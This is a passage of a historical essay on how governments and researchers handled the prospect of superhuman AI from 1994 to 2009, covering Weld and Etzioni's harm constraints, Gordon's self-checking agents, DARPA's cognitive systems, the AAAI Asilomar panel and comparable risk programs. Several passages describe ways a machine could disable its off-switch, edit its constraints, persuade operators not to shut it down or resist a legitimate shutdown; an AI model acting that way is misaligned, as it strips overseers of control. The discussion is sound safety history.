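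Lack of familiarity is probably not the whole explanation. The 23 members included Maynard Holliday of the company Evolution Robotics and Peter Diamandis of the X Prize Foundation, who later founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. The committee also referred readers to signed summaries of talks at its workshop on responsible development. It thought the summaries contained interesting observations on society, and it called addressing the kinds of issues they raised critical. But one speaker's summary does not have the authority of a committee finding, and Congress had asked for the committee's assessment.

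### What followed

The nanotechnology initiative's agencies planned $38.5 million of research on environmental, health and safety risks for 2006, about 3.5 percent of the roughly $1.1 billion they had reported for all nanotechnology in 2005. The group Environmental Defense wanted $100 million a year. In 2005 the National Science Foundation also funded two Centers for Nanotechnology in Society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Arizona center took an interest in human enhancement, which the law's clause on superhuman AI also covers.

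There is no known record of the initiative using the clause to start a program on superhuman AI, or of the Council returning to the topic it had set aside. The published totals are too broad to rule out that an individual grant touched on the subject.

The clause and the order for the AI study were both still in the law as amended through December 2022. In 2017 Congress changed the reviews from every three years to every four by replacing "triennial" with "quadrennial" throughout the section. The one-time study is now assigned to the "first quadrennial review", although the first review of any kind had appeared in 2006. The change looks mechanical. Read very literally, the new wording could require the Council to give Congress the study again, but there is no known sign that anyone has read it this way.

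Sherman returned to the subject in *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Sherman, 2021), where he proposed adding "AI safety and control" to another bill. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026), he asked Congress to endorse research with AI companies on controlling systems that might develop ambition, preserve or copy themselves, or set their own goals. In his 2023 speech he still expected engineered intelligence to matter only in the second half of the century, but his case for early work had never depended on a near date.

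### The European reply

The European Commission asked its own expert group to consider converging technologies. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, wrote the group's report, *Converging Technologies: Shaping the Future of European Societies* (2004). The group agreed that the four fields were converging and that Europe should support them, but it distrusted the American starting point.

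Roco and Bainbridge had started with what technology might do for human performance. The European group wanted funders to start with a need society had agreed on, then ask which technologies would help. It also wanted social scientists and humanities scholars to take part from the beginning, because it feared that the most enthusiastic technologists would otherwise set goals for everyone else.

The group preferred engineering "for the mind" to engineering "of the mind". A device that translates speech would be an example of the first, and an implant that changes how its owner thinks would be an example of the second. The group also warned that belief in technology without limits could encourage people to look for technical solutions to social problems, and it asked for attention to what the technologies could not do.

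These are good reasons to be cautious about promises, but they apply less well to warnings. A funder can decline to pursue a superhuman machine because society has not asked for one, but that does not help if someone else builds it, as Vinge had expected. Starting from agreed social needs also gives little weight to a danger most of the public has not yet heard of.

### Robot rights in Britain

The British government encountered the subject through a survey of possible futures. Its Horizon Scanning Centre, part of the Office of Science and Innovation, commissioned about 250 short papers on developments that might affect policy over the next 50 years, and released them in December 2006. A horizon scan collects a wide range of possibilities from published work and expert opinion so that officials can think about them in advance. Unlike a Delphi forecast such as RAND's, it does not have to establish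 that any of them is likely. Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, stressed that the aim was to explore possibilities, not to predict the future.

In one of the papers, on robot rights, the consultancy Outsights and the polling company Ipsos MORI suggested that a great change might come in 20 to 50 years if robots could reproduce, improve themselves or achieve true artificial intelligence. People might then call for robots to have rights. Robots with full rights might vote, pay taxes and perhaps do military service, and the state might owe them benefits such as housing and a kind of health care.

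The paper received a lot of press coverage, mostly about robots voting. A machine that can improve itself is also the first step in Good's intelligence explosion, so the same premise raises the question of whether people could control it. If such a machine became far more intelligent than people, that question would matter much more than what housing the state owed it.

Before a public debate in London in April 2007, the British roboticists Owen Holland, Noel Sharkey and Alan Winfield criticized the quality of the discussion, and Holland called the paper shallow and poorly informed. They were more worried about robots that governments and companies were already developing, including military robots that might choose their own targets and machines that might replace human care for old people.

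Their complaint about evidence was fair, because a paper of a page or two could not support detailed claims about the legal status of machines that did not exist. But the government had asked for a broad set of possibilities, and a scan that left out everything experts considered unlikely would have been little use for finding surprises. The paper counts as a very small commissioned study. There is no known record that the government followed it with research on controlling such machines.

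### Does speculation waste attention?

Nordmann developed the roboticists' kind of complaint into a general argument in his article *If and Then* (2007). He criticized a common pattern in the ethics of new technology. A writer might argue, for example, that if nanotechnology lets people build superhuman machines, then we must decide now how to live with them. By the second half of the sentence, the reader has started to treat a possibility as something that is on its way.

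Nordmann thought this mattered because researchers, committees and readers have limited time for ethical questions, and attention to imaginary machines leaves less for things that are already affecting people. Speculation can also help a technology's promoters, since even a warning that it will transform humanity makes it sound powerful and worth funding.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that a rule against speculative cases would exclude some of the most important questions and delay ethical guidance for science until it was too late to be useful. How much attention a possibility deserves depends on how much is at stake as well as how likely it is, which is why people buy fire insurance for houses that will probably never burn down.

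Her argument is weaker when applied to superintelligence, because insurers can estimate the risk of fire from past fires, but nobody in 2008 could calculate the probability of a superhuman machine. If high stakes alone justified attention, anyone could claim it by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Nordmann was right that a writer who says "if" still has to explain why the possibility is credible.

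However, there is little sign that superhuman AI drew much attention away from other topics. The National Research Council covered it in a few sentences and devoted most of a chapter to nanomaterials, workers and regulation. Paying one researcher $200,000 a year would have taken less than 0.02 percent of the initiative's annual spending. The scarcity argument does not count against having one person study superintelligence, though it does count against making it the main subject of nanotechnology ethics.

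A more useful test might have been whether any useful work could be done at the time. In 2006 a committee could have recommended research on the unpluggability problem, which NASA's lunar factory team had raised in 1980 and which researchers could have studied with existing computers. It could not have written safety standards for a superhuman machine, because it would not have known what to regulate.

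## Grants for safe machines and for human-level AI, 1994 to 2009

While officials debated whether superhuman AI was worth discussing, the US Navy helped fund work by a few computer scientists on how to stop ordinary programs from doing harm. Over the same years, DARPA and institutions in Asia and Europe funded machines meant to think more like people.

### Weld and Etzioni's First Law

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington asked how to stop machines from "causing us harm in the process of obeying our orders". In their example, a robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Weld and Etzioni offered a partial answer for programs that make plans.

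A planning program searches for a series of actions that will turn the present situation into the one its user wants. Weld and Etzioni gave it two kinds of constraint, where C is some condition in the world:

- "dont-disturb" C: if C is true at the start, it must still be true after every action.
- "restore" C: if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the user's goal requires otherwise.

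A "dont-disturb" constraint overrides the user's orders, as Asimov's First Law does. The user's orders override a "restore" constraint, because it only concerns tidiness, such as closing drawers and hanging up phones.

Their main example was a program with orders to bring disk use below 90 percent. Its user adds the constraint that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. The program considers deleting a file called paper.tex, compares the effect of the deletion with the constraint, and finds a violation unless the file is on tape. It then has four options:

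- Disavow the harm, if the effect was already true at the start. Here it wasn't, because the file exists.
- Confront it, if the action does damage only under certain conditions, by making sure that those conditions don't hold. Deletion always removes the file, so this fails too.
- Evade it, by copying the file to tape first.
- Refuse the action and look for another way to free up space.

Each check takes little computation. The work grows with the number of effects times the number of terms in the constraint, so three effects and a constraint with four terms need about a dozen comparisons. Weld and Etzioni had considered giving the program a complete ranking of possible outcomes instead, but it might then have had to examine every plan to find the best one. The total computation their own method needs is harder to predict, because ruling out actions can shorten a search but can also make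 it much deeper or keep it running forever.

Vinge had argued the year before that people would prefer machines without strict rules because rules make a machine less able. Weld and Etzioni expected instead that society would reject autonomous machines unless someone could make them safe. Neither Vinge nor they had market data, but Weld and Etzioni showed that at least one kind of rule took little computation to check.

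#### What the constraints leave out

The program has to avoid causing new violations, but it need not correct old ones. If a user wants all of Gore's files kept private and one is already public, the program can leave that file alone. This means the constraints can never contradict each other, because a program that changes nothing breaks none of them.

Weld and Etzioni's paper also leaves out the part of Asimov's law about harm through inaction. They suggested extending the constraints to other people's actions, but thought users would find such a program extremely annoying. It might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

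The method assumes that the program knows everything relevant about the world, that only the program changes the world, and that the result of every action is certain. Weld and Etzioni considered weakening these assumptions the most important open problem. They did not claim that their constraints were the right way to represent harm.

Someone could in principle have applied the idea to the off-switch problem that NASA's lunar factory team had raised in 1980. A "dont-disturb" constraint on the condition "the switch works" would rule out any plan in which the machine knowingly disables its switch, but not one that breaks the switch in a way the machine failed to predict or that persuades the operator never to use it. It would give no protection if the machine could edit its list of constraints.

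Weld and Etzioni credited two grants from the Office of Naval Research, three from the National Science Foundation and a University of Washington research fund. This counts as "funding research" on the scale of engagement. Listing six sources for one conference paper suggests that the money supported their planning research in general, and it is weak evidence that either agency had asked for work on safety.

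### Gordon's machines that learn and check themselves

A machine that learns is harder to constrain, because it may change a safe plan into an unsafe one. Diana Gordon worked on this problem from about 1998 at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, the Navy's research center. Her fullest account, *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon 2011), first appeared in a journal in 2000. She presented it as an answer to Weld and Etzioni's call for work on the First Law.

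Gordon thought that the law itself was too general to build into a machine. Engineers first had to turn it into specific rules that a computer could test, such as "Never delete a user's file". Her machines then followed a cycle:

1. People or a learning program design a plan, and a computer verifies that it obeys the rules.
2. The machine goes to work and changes its plan when conditions change.
3. After every change, it verifies the plan again.
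4. If the new plan breaks a rule, the check produces an example of how, and the machine tries another change or repairs the plan.

The verification method, model checking, searches through every situation the plan could lead to. It requires a plan with a limited number of states, such as "collecting" or "delivering", and fixed conditions for moving between them.

#### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's example was a mission to another planet. One rover collects samples and data far from the lander, and a second carries them to the lander, which transmits data to Earth. Gordon set two rules for the mission, and the original plans obeyed both. The second rover must never make a delivery while the lander is transmitting, and whenever the first rover hands something over, the lander must eventually receive a delivery.

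Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander removes "transmit" from its plan. If every possible sequence of events obeyed the rules before, the new plan doesn't need to be checked, because removing an action only eliminates some of those sequences.

Suppose instead that the lander learns to transmit while in its receiving state. This adds new sequences of events, which the lander has to check. If the carrying rover could be delivering at that moment, the check shows that "deliver" and "transmit" can happen together, and the lander must discard the change.

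Gordon proved which kinds of change need a new check when all the machines share one plan:

| Change to the plan | Rules that something must never happen | Rules that one event must eventually follow another |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a step, or allow it in fewer cases | Safe | Safe |
| Redirect some cases from one existing step to another | Safe | Check again |
| Add a step, or allow it in more cases | Check again | Check again |

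Redirecting cases may create a loop, which can break a rule about what must eventually happen. The rover could cycle through permitted actions forever and never make its delivery. If each machine keeps its own plan, only the results for removal still hold.

Removal can leave a plan that obeys every rule only because it permits nothing. Gordon noted that the machine must therefore also check that it hasn't made its plan useless.

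#### The price of a check

In Gordon's larger experiments, three machines with 45 states each had 91,125 combined states. A full recheck of an "eventually" rule after adding a step took about 48 minutes on average. Her fastest method examined only what the change had affected and took six millionths of a second, making it about half a billion times faster. But on these plans, half of its verdicts wrongly rejected an acceptable change. Gordon thought this mattered little, since a machine could test a long series of changes in the time one full check would take.

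The number of combined states still grows exponentially with the number of machines. Ten machines with 45 states each would have about 3.4 × 10^16 combined states. The method also did not cover plans that involve chance or rules with deadlines. She left the repair of faulty plans for later.

NASA's lunar factory team had feared that a machine able to change its own programs could "program around" its rules. Gordon showed that a machine can change its plan and still keep to a rule, provided that it always runs the check and cannot alter the checker. Her machines could change only their plans, so they could not get around the check. A far more capable machine might be able to, and her proof covers the behavior of the plan but not the security of the system around it.

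The Office of Naval Research paid for the work together with a Defense Department program for university research. The work was closer to a safety program than most of the earlier cases because it lasted several years at a government laboratory. It falls short of the definition because her machines were simple and her concerns were viruses, factories, planetary rovers and communications networks. One of her examples was a 1991 breakdown at AT&T. The company had connected its own generators to New York's electricity grid to relieve a shortage, and the resulting failures shut down air travel across the country.

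Gordon thanked a Stan Sadin for advice. This was probably the Stanley Sadin who started NASA's study of machine intelligence in 1977, since Gordon also mentioned plans for automated laboratories in orbit. If so, at least one official had kept an interest in the subject for more than twenty years, though we can't tell from an acknowledgment what they discussed.

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001), presented at a workshop in Seattle, was another response to Weld and Etzioni.

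### Rules for robots that may kill

By 2006 the American military was using many robots and expected to give them more autonomy. The question became how a robot could use lethal force lawfully, which is nearly the reverse of Asimov's question of how to keep robots from harming people.

The Army Research Office paid Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, for *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, a study of how to keep armed robots within the laws of war (contract listed in Arkin 2009). He designed an "ethical governor", a separate component between the part of the robot that decides what to do and the part that moves it. The governor checks each lethal action the robot proposes against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and can block it before the robot acts.

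In his 117-page technical report of 2007, Arkin called these steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision", a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). As in Weld and Etzioni's design, a rule can veto an action whatever the orders are. The design also has a similar weakness, because the governor can judge an action only from what the robot has perceived. A robot that mistakes a civilian for a soldier may pass the check and still commit a crime.

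The Office of Naval Research commissioned a broader study from philosophers and a roboticist at California Polytechnic State University. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), supported by two Navy awards, covered risk, ethics and design. Over about 14 years, the office had supported Weld and Etzioni, Gordon, and this study, but there is no sign of a plan connecting the three.

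Both military studies were about machines that would act on a battlefield without a person approving each decision. They have more in common with the 1980s debates over reliability and responsibility than with the debate over superintelligence. But their sponsors accepted that someone should study how to limit autonomous machines before the machines were in wide use, a principle the lunar factory team had urged on NASA.

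### DARPA pays for systems that know what they're doing

DARPA spent far more on making machines think. In 2002 it revived the computing office that Licklider had once led and focused it on "cognitive systems". In *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* (2002), Ronald Brachman, the office's director, and Zachary Lemnios, his deputy, presented the program as a return to Licklider's idea of a partnership between people and computers.

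Brachman and Lemnios mainly argued that fast processors and cheap memory had led engineers to build systems too complicated for anyone to understand, operate or repair. They wanted computers that could learn from experience, explain their actions, detect their own faults and reconfigure themselves. They hoped this would make the systems "more responsible for their own behavior and maintenance". Brachman called this aim *Systems That Know What They're Doing* in a speech that year.

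Brachman and Lemnios also gave reasons to try again after the failures of the 1980s. They wrote that hardware would soon match the computing power of "animal and perhaps human brains", that neuroscience had advanced, and that AI had proved useful in deep space missions and speech recognition. Their hardware argument resembled Moravec's and Kurzweil's, but they drew no conclusion about what would happen once computers passed the human brain.

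DARPA promised "a new era of cognitive capabilities for humans and computer systems" when it announced the program and invited proposals. By 2004, according to Nextgov's *DARPA aims for machine cognition* (2004), the office had listed what a "truly intelligent machine" needed, including learning and reasoning in the real world, natural language, memory of particular events, and "self-aware reflection". Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) explained in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the office wanted all of these together because a system's intelligence would come from their combination.

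#### The money

The US Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2005), one of the documents that explain its research spending to Congress, puts the cognitive computing budget at $149.8 million for 2005. DARPA planned to double that by 2010. Congress and later changes of plan kept it much lower, as the department's sheets from 2007 and 2008 show:

| Fiscal year | Planned in February 2005 ($ million) | Later figure ($ million) |
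|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 200.8 | 159.2 |
| 2007 | 241.0 | 165.4 |
| 2008 | 263.4 | 174.7 |
| 2009 | 274.2 | 145.3 (requested) |

The total for 2005 to 2008 was still about $649 million. Congress cut about $41 million from the 2007 budget. Part of the later decline occurred because some of the technology succeeded, and DARPA moved it to another budget line to prepare it for military use.

This budget line also covered networks and computer security, so only part of the money paid for work on thinking machines. The best-known program was the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), which received $39.2 million in 2007. DARPA promoted it as help for overworked commanders. By 2007, the program had produced an assistant that could learn its user's interests and priorities, sort email and prepare briefings.

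Another program, Integrated Learning, taught computers to plan medical evacuations and airspace use from a single demonstration by an expert. DARPA compared the results with those of human novices, a much lower standard than superintelligence.

The work closest to an artificial mind was on "bio-inspired cognition", which later became the Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures program. Researchers were to base software on what scientists knew of the brain, so that it would "emulate human performance" in applying past experience to new situations. DARPA planned to test the systems with a "cognitive decathlon" of separate skills such as vision and memory, then with harder problems that required many skills at once. In August 2007 the office was considering a public contest between different ways of building brainlike systems, according to Route Fifty's *No robot left behind* (2007).

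#### Abilities that also make a machine hard to stop

DARPA's goals overlapped closely with the four abilities that the 1980 team had thought a machine would need to defeat its off-switch. DARPA wanted PAL to examine its own behavior and learn from it. It wanted other systems to reconfigure themselves and to "learn and manipulate their own models and concepts". Its Bootstrapped Learning program was meant to let soldiers reprogram a machine by teaching it instead of rewriting its code, an approach close to automatic programming.

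The overlap is partly in wording, since a program that adjusts how it sorts email is far from being able to rebuild its power supply. But DARPA was funding early versions of all four abilities under one budget line, so unpluggability would have been a natural problem for the office to fund.

The Self-Regenerative Systems program, budgeted at $12.8 million in 2007, was meant to produce military computers that recovered automatically after a failure or an attack. It also aimed to stop attacks by insiders, partly by inferring the goals of the people operating the system. Such a computer has to distinguish a legitimate shutdown from sabotage. If it mistakes one for the other, it may resist a legitimate shutdown even though it has no goal of self-preservation.

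DARPA paid for some work on control in the everyday sense. PAL was supposed to ask questions when unsure, accept advice in ordinary language, and translate that advice into a form that allowed "verification of purpose and intent". These features would make a machine more likely to do what its user meant, which the literal-minded bulldozer driver in the 1980 study failed to do. They depend on the machine seeking correction, or at least not avoiding it.

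#### Could the two kinds of work have been combined?

There is no known record of DARPA applying Weld and Etzioni's constraints or Gordon's checks to its cognitive systems. The reason may have been technical. Weld and Etzioni's constraints assumed a world without surprises, but DARPA wanted machines that could cope with surprises. Gordon's checks required a complete list of states, which nobody could write for an assistant that learned from years of its user's email.

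Even when engineers can't verify a complicated program, they can verify a small, fixed component that stands between it and the outside world, as Arkin's governor did. An assistant might have learned how to sort messages, for example, while a verified component prevented it from deleting any. Extending such guarantees from small plans to large learning systems was a research problem, and a few percent of DARPA's budget would have paid for several groups to work on it.

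### De Garis's artificial brains

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, tried to build brainlike machines and expected them to lead to a catastrophe. He spent most of the 1990s at ATR, a laboratory near Kyoto that the Japanese government and telecommunications companies jointly funded. In 2000 he moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which went bankrupt the next year. He then worked at Utah State University before moving to China, where he joined Wuhan University and later Xiamen University.

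De Garis's method was to evolve a brain in pieces. A computer generated a population of small neural networks at random, tested how well each performed a simple task such as recognizing a shape, kept the best, and made altered copies of them. After many rounds, one network usually did the job well enough to serve as a module. People then connected thousands of modules into a larger system that could control a robot. In Japan the robot was to be a mechanical kitten. Special hardware sped up the evolution, but the kitten never got the brain of tens of millions of artificial neurons that de Garis had planned.

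At Xiamen he led a project to build what he called China's first artificial brain. It had a budget of 10.5 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for 20 people from 2008 to 2011. DARPA spent about that much every three days on its cognitive computing line. He planned to build 10,000 or more modules, which was ambitious for the budget but far short of a human mind.

De Garis set out his warning most fully in the book *The Artilect War* (2005). "Artilect" was his word for an artificial intellect vastly superior to people. He predicted that humanity would split into Cosmists, who would want to build such machines, and Terrans, who would consider the risk of extinction too great and would kill to stop them from being built. He thought a war between the two groups, fought with late 21st-century weapons, could kill billions of people. He sided with the Cosmists, though with serious misgivings.

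His scenario differs from the usual fear of machines escaping control because people fight each other before any such machine exists. Even perfect control over the machines might therefore not prevent the war unless the Terrans trusted it. The scenario's weak point is its assumption that the two sides could not compromise, for example by agreeing to an enforceable limit on the machines' capabilities.

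His method would also have made control harder, because evolved modules can work without anyone understanding why. Gordon's kind of check would have been very difficult to apply to thousands of them. There is no known record that any of his funders paid for research on the dangers he described. They had some excuse, because the modules were primitive and he himself placed the war many decades away.

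### Singularity University moves into NASA Ames

In February 2009 Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, an unaccredited school at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Simon "Pete" Worden, the center's director, supported the idea. The school leased space in a research park on the site, and companies including Google backed it. Its first course, that summer, lasted nine weeks, cost $25,000 and took about 40 students.

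The students studied fields that the founders expected to advance exponentially, including AI, robotics, biotechnology and nanotechnology. They then worked in teams on ideas for helping a billion people within ten years. "Singularity" in the school's name therefore referred mostly to rapid and beneficial technical change. Kurzweil expected superhuman intelligence, but he expected people to merge with it, as he had told Congress in 2003.

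NASA provided only premises and a famous address, which puts it at the lowest level of the scale. As with Vinge's essay, a reader could mistake the address for an endorsement. There is no known record that the lease led NASA to study the control of superhuman machines.

### The AI researchers' own panel

Publicity about the singularity prompted AI researchers to examine the subject themselves. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he co-chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to separate the "myths and potential realities" in people's anxieties, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should limit what autonomous systems could do.

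AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members. Three of them had worked on Asimov's First Law: Oren Etzioni, Milind Tambe and Diana Spears, who appears to be Diana Gordon under a later name. Another member, Thomas Dietterich, had worked on machine learning for DARPA's PAL program. The panel therefore included people from both kinds of publicly funded work, but AAAI, their professional association, had brought them together.

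After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA. In an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the comparison with reservations. The biologists had met during a moratorium, in response to sudden progress, while AI researchers were often disappointed by progress in their field.

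#### What the panel concluded

One subgroup studied the pace of AI and the fear of losing control, and reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion. The panel as a whole was skeptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control. But its members agreed that more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors" of complex systems would be valuable. Gordon had been doing similar work ten years earlier.

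Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish its possible forms, so that they could better estimate its likelihood and risks. Yet the subgroup proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. The panel had limited grounds for reassuring the public if the term still needed a definition and the likelihood still needed study.

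Its main evidence was slow progress, which was a fair reason to doubt that superintelligence would arrive soon. Slow progress is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument only applies once machines can do the work of their designers. Progress could be slow until then and still speed up greatly afterward.

Another subgroup examined nearer-term problems, including privacy, machines that explain their goals and uncertainties, and smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also imagined computer viruses that could learn about their victims over long periods and then act in secret. The panel knew of no such attacks but recommended research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Unlike the National Research Council in 2006, the AI researchers were willing to act without data when a danger looked like an extension of a familiar one.

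The remaining subgroup dealt with ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake in medicine or in choosing a military target.

#### No agency in the room

Horvitz and Selman's report names no government agency as the panel's convener or funder, whereas an Academy study would have had a sponsor expecting its findings. The report mentions "new research investments" without saying who should make them, so officials at DARPA or the National Science Foundation could assume the advice was meant for someone else.

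In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt the subject needed careful study but saw "no high urgency for immediate action". Members had regarded the warnings as alarmist and as coming from outside AI. They were only partly right about the source, since many of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll had shared the worry.

Selman added that many AI researchers had changed their minds within about five years, mainly because computer vision was finally starting to work. The panel also had a successor, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the study back to the discussions of 2008 and 2009.

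## Speculative risks that did get lasting programs

Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which nobody had yet observed, and the US government issued rules on it 16 months later. Asteroid impacts and the social effects of genetics also got lasting programs, as did the safety of highly capable AI, though not until 2023.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy the result. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, the cancer researcher Robert Pollack phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

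By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to move genes between species. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy gave the task to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments, such as putting DNA from tumor viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal sponsor of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, which it did in October.

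About 150 people met at Asilomar the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and NIH issued detailed guidelines on June 23, 1976. The guidelines combined weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory with physical barriers, which ranged from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room with airlocks. For one grade of weakened bacteria, NIH wanted the foreign DNA to survive in no more than one in 100 million. If a billion of these bacteria escaped, the foreign DNA would survive in at most about ten, and a sealed room made such an escape unlikely.

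The rules needed little money of their own because NIH made compliance a condition of the grants that most of the researchers depended on. The rules did not cover companies that took no federal money. Congress debated several bills to cover them, but passed none.

NIH then paid for experiments to test the danger. In the late 1970s, two of its scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice hardly ever became infected. NIH loosened its guidelines in steps from 1979, but they were still in force in the 2020s.

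This history weakens the National Research Council's 2006 argument that standards for superhuman AI would be premature. NIH wrote standards for a hazard with no known victims, then collected data and revised them. But NIH had the advantage that laboratory workers already knew how to handle dangerous microbes, and scientists could already do the experiments that worried people. Containment is also better suited to bacteria than to the machines Vinge described, which could persuade people to release them.

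### Asteroid impacts

The astronomer Fletcher Watson estimated in 1941 how often asteroids hit the Earth, using the first three that astronomers had seen come close. Few scientists took much interest until 1980, when Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had ended the age of the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the hazard at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981, less than a year after its lunar factory team had raised the unpluggability problem. For several years, NASA did little about either of these remote dangers.

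In 1989 an asteroid passed close to Earth, and a society of aerospace engineers called for studies of how to find such objects and stop them. In 1990 Congress told NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting or destroying them.

The first of these workshops produced NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* in 1992. It justified the work by arguing that a large impact is extremely unlikely in any given year but would be so catastrophic that it is "prudent to assess the nature of the threat". Rebecca Roache later defended speculative ethics with similar reasoning, but the asteroid workshop could quantify the danger. It estimated that about 2,000 asteroids more than a kilometer wide crossed the Earth's orbit, that astronomers knew of fewer than a tenth of them, and that one hit the Earth less than once in 100,000 years on average. The chance of such an impact in any century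 is therefore less than about one in a thousand.

The workshop also proposed a survey for NASA to carry out. Six new telescopes, each with a mirror about 2.5 meters across, would photograph a large part of the sky every month and find about 91 percent of the dangerous large asteroids in 25 years. The survey would most likely show that none of them would hit the Earth within a century. If one was on course to hit, people would probably have several decades to deflect it.

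NASA estimated that the whole network would cost about $50 million to build. The report gives the running costs as $8 million to $10 million a year in one place and $10 million to $15 million in another. Other countries were to pay more than half. The proposed American budget totaled $47 million from 1993 to 2000, with no more than $8 million in any year.

NASA did not build the six telescopes. In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and Congress asked for a program to find asteroids more than a kilometer wide. A second group drew up another five-year budget in NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report*. In testimony to a House subcommittee on May 21, 1998, reproduced in part by SpaceRef, the NASA official Carl Pilcher committed the agency to finding 90 percent of the large asteroids within ten years, which was by then the Spaceguard goal. The program began that year,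 17 years after the first workshop, with about $4 million a year.

#### A duty without a budget

In 2005 Congress made the task much harder by ordering NASA to find 90 percent of all near-Earth objects at least 460 feet across by 2020, because even one object of that size could devastate a region. The law set a numerical target and a deadline, which made it far stronger than the nanotechnology law's instruction to consider superhuman AI.

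It still brought no money at first. According to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search for the next five years. That was about 0.02 percent of its budget and less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that as late as 2014, only one full-time employee oversaw the program.

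The budget began to rise in 2010, when the White House proposed a fivefold increase, and it reached $150 million about a decade later. The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* summarizes the pattern as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". Near misses and the Jupiter impact led Congress to issue instructions, but the money came more from decisions inside the government, including a 2009 review of human spaceflight that suggested sending astronauts to a near-Earth asteroid. This gave NASA a second reason to look for asteroids, one that fitted its ordinary work.

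The budget had already reached $20 million by 2013, when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. NASA formally took on planetary defense in 2016, according to Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*.

NASA-funded work found more than 98 percent of the first 30,000 known near-Earth objects. In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit. NASA missed the 2020 deadline for its 90 percent detection target, but it is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, that should reach the target within 10 to 12 years, according to Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*.

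Even this program has trouble getting money for unusual opportunities. The asteroid Apophis will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029, and NASA was considering reusing an existing spacecraft to study it. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) notes that the agency's 2026 budget request proposed ending that mission.

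### A share of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of human DNA, got its ethics program mainly because James Watson decided it should have one. Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed Berg's letter in 1974, became head of NIH's genome office in 1988. At the press conference on his appointment, he said part of the project's money would go to studying its social effects.

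People had reason to worry about these effects. American states had once sterilized people in the name of better heredity, and in the 1970s some employers and insurers had turned away healthy carriers of the sickle-cell gene. In 1988 the National Research Council and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment each published a study of the planned project, and the Office's study included a chapter on ethics.

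NIH and the Department of Energy jointly funded the Human Genome Project. NIH's program on ethical, legal and social implications began in 1990 with about 3 percent of NIH's genome budget, and the share later rose to 5 percent. In 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum for NIH. NIH spent about $60 million on the project in 1990 and about $370 million in 2003, so funding for the ethics program grew from less than $2 million a year to more than $18 million without anyone having to argue for each increase.

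The program gave grants for research on privacy, on fairness in insurance and employment, and on how doctors should offer genetic tests. A House committee complained in 1992 that the program had no good way to turn the results into policy. Congress banned genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers in 2008, but it is hard to say how much the research contributed.

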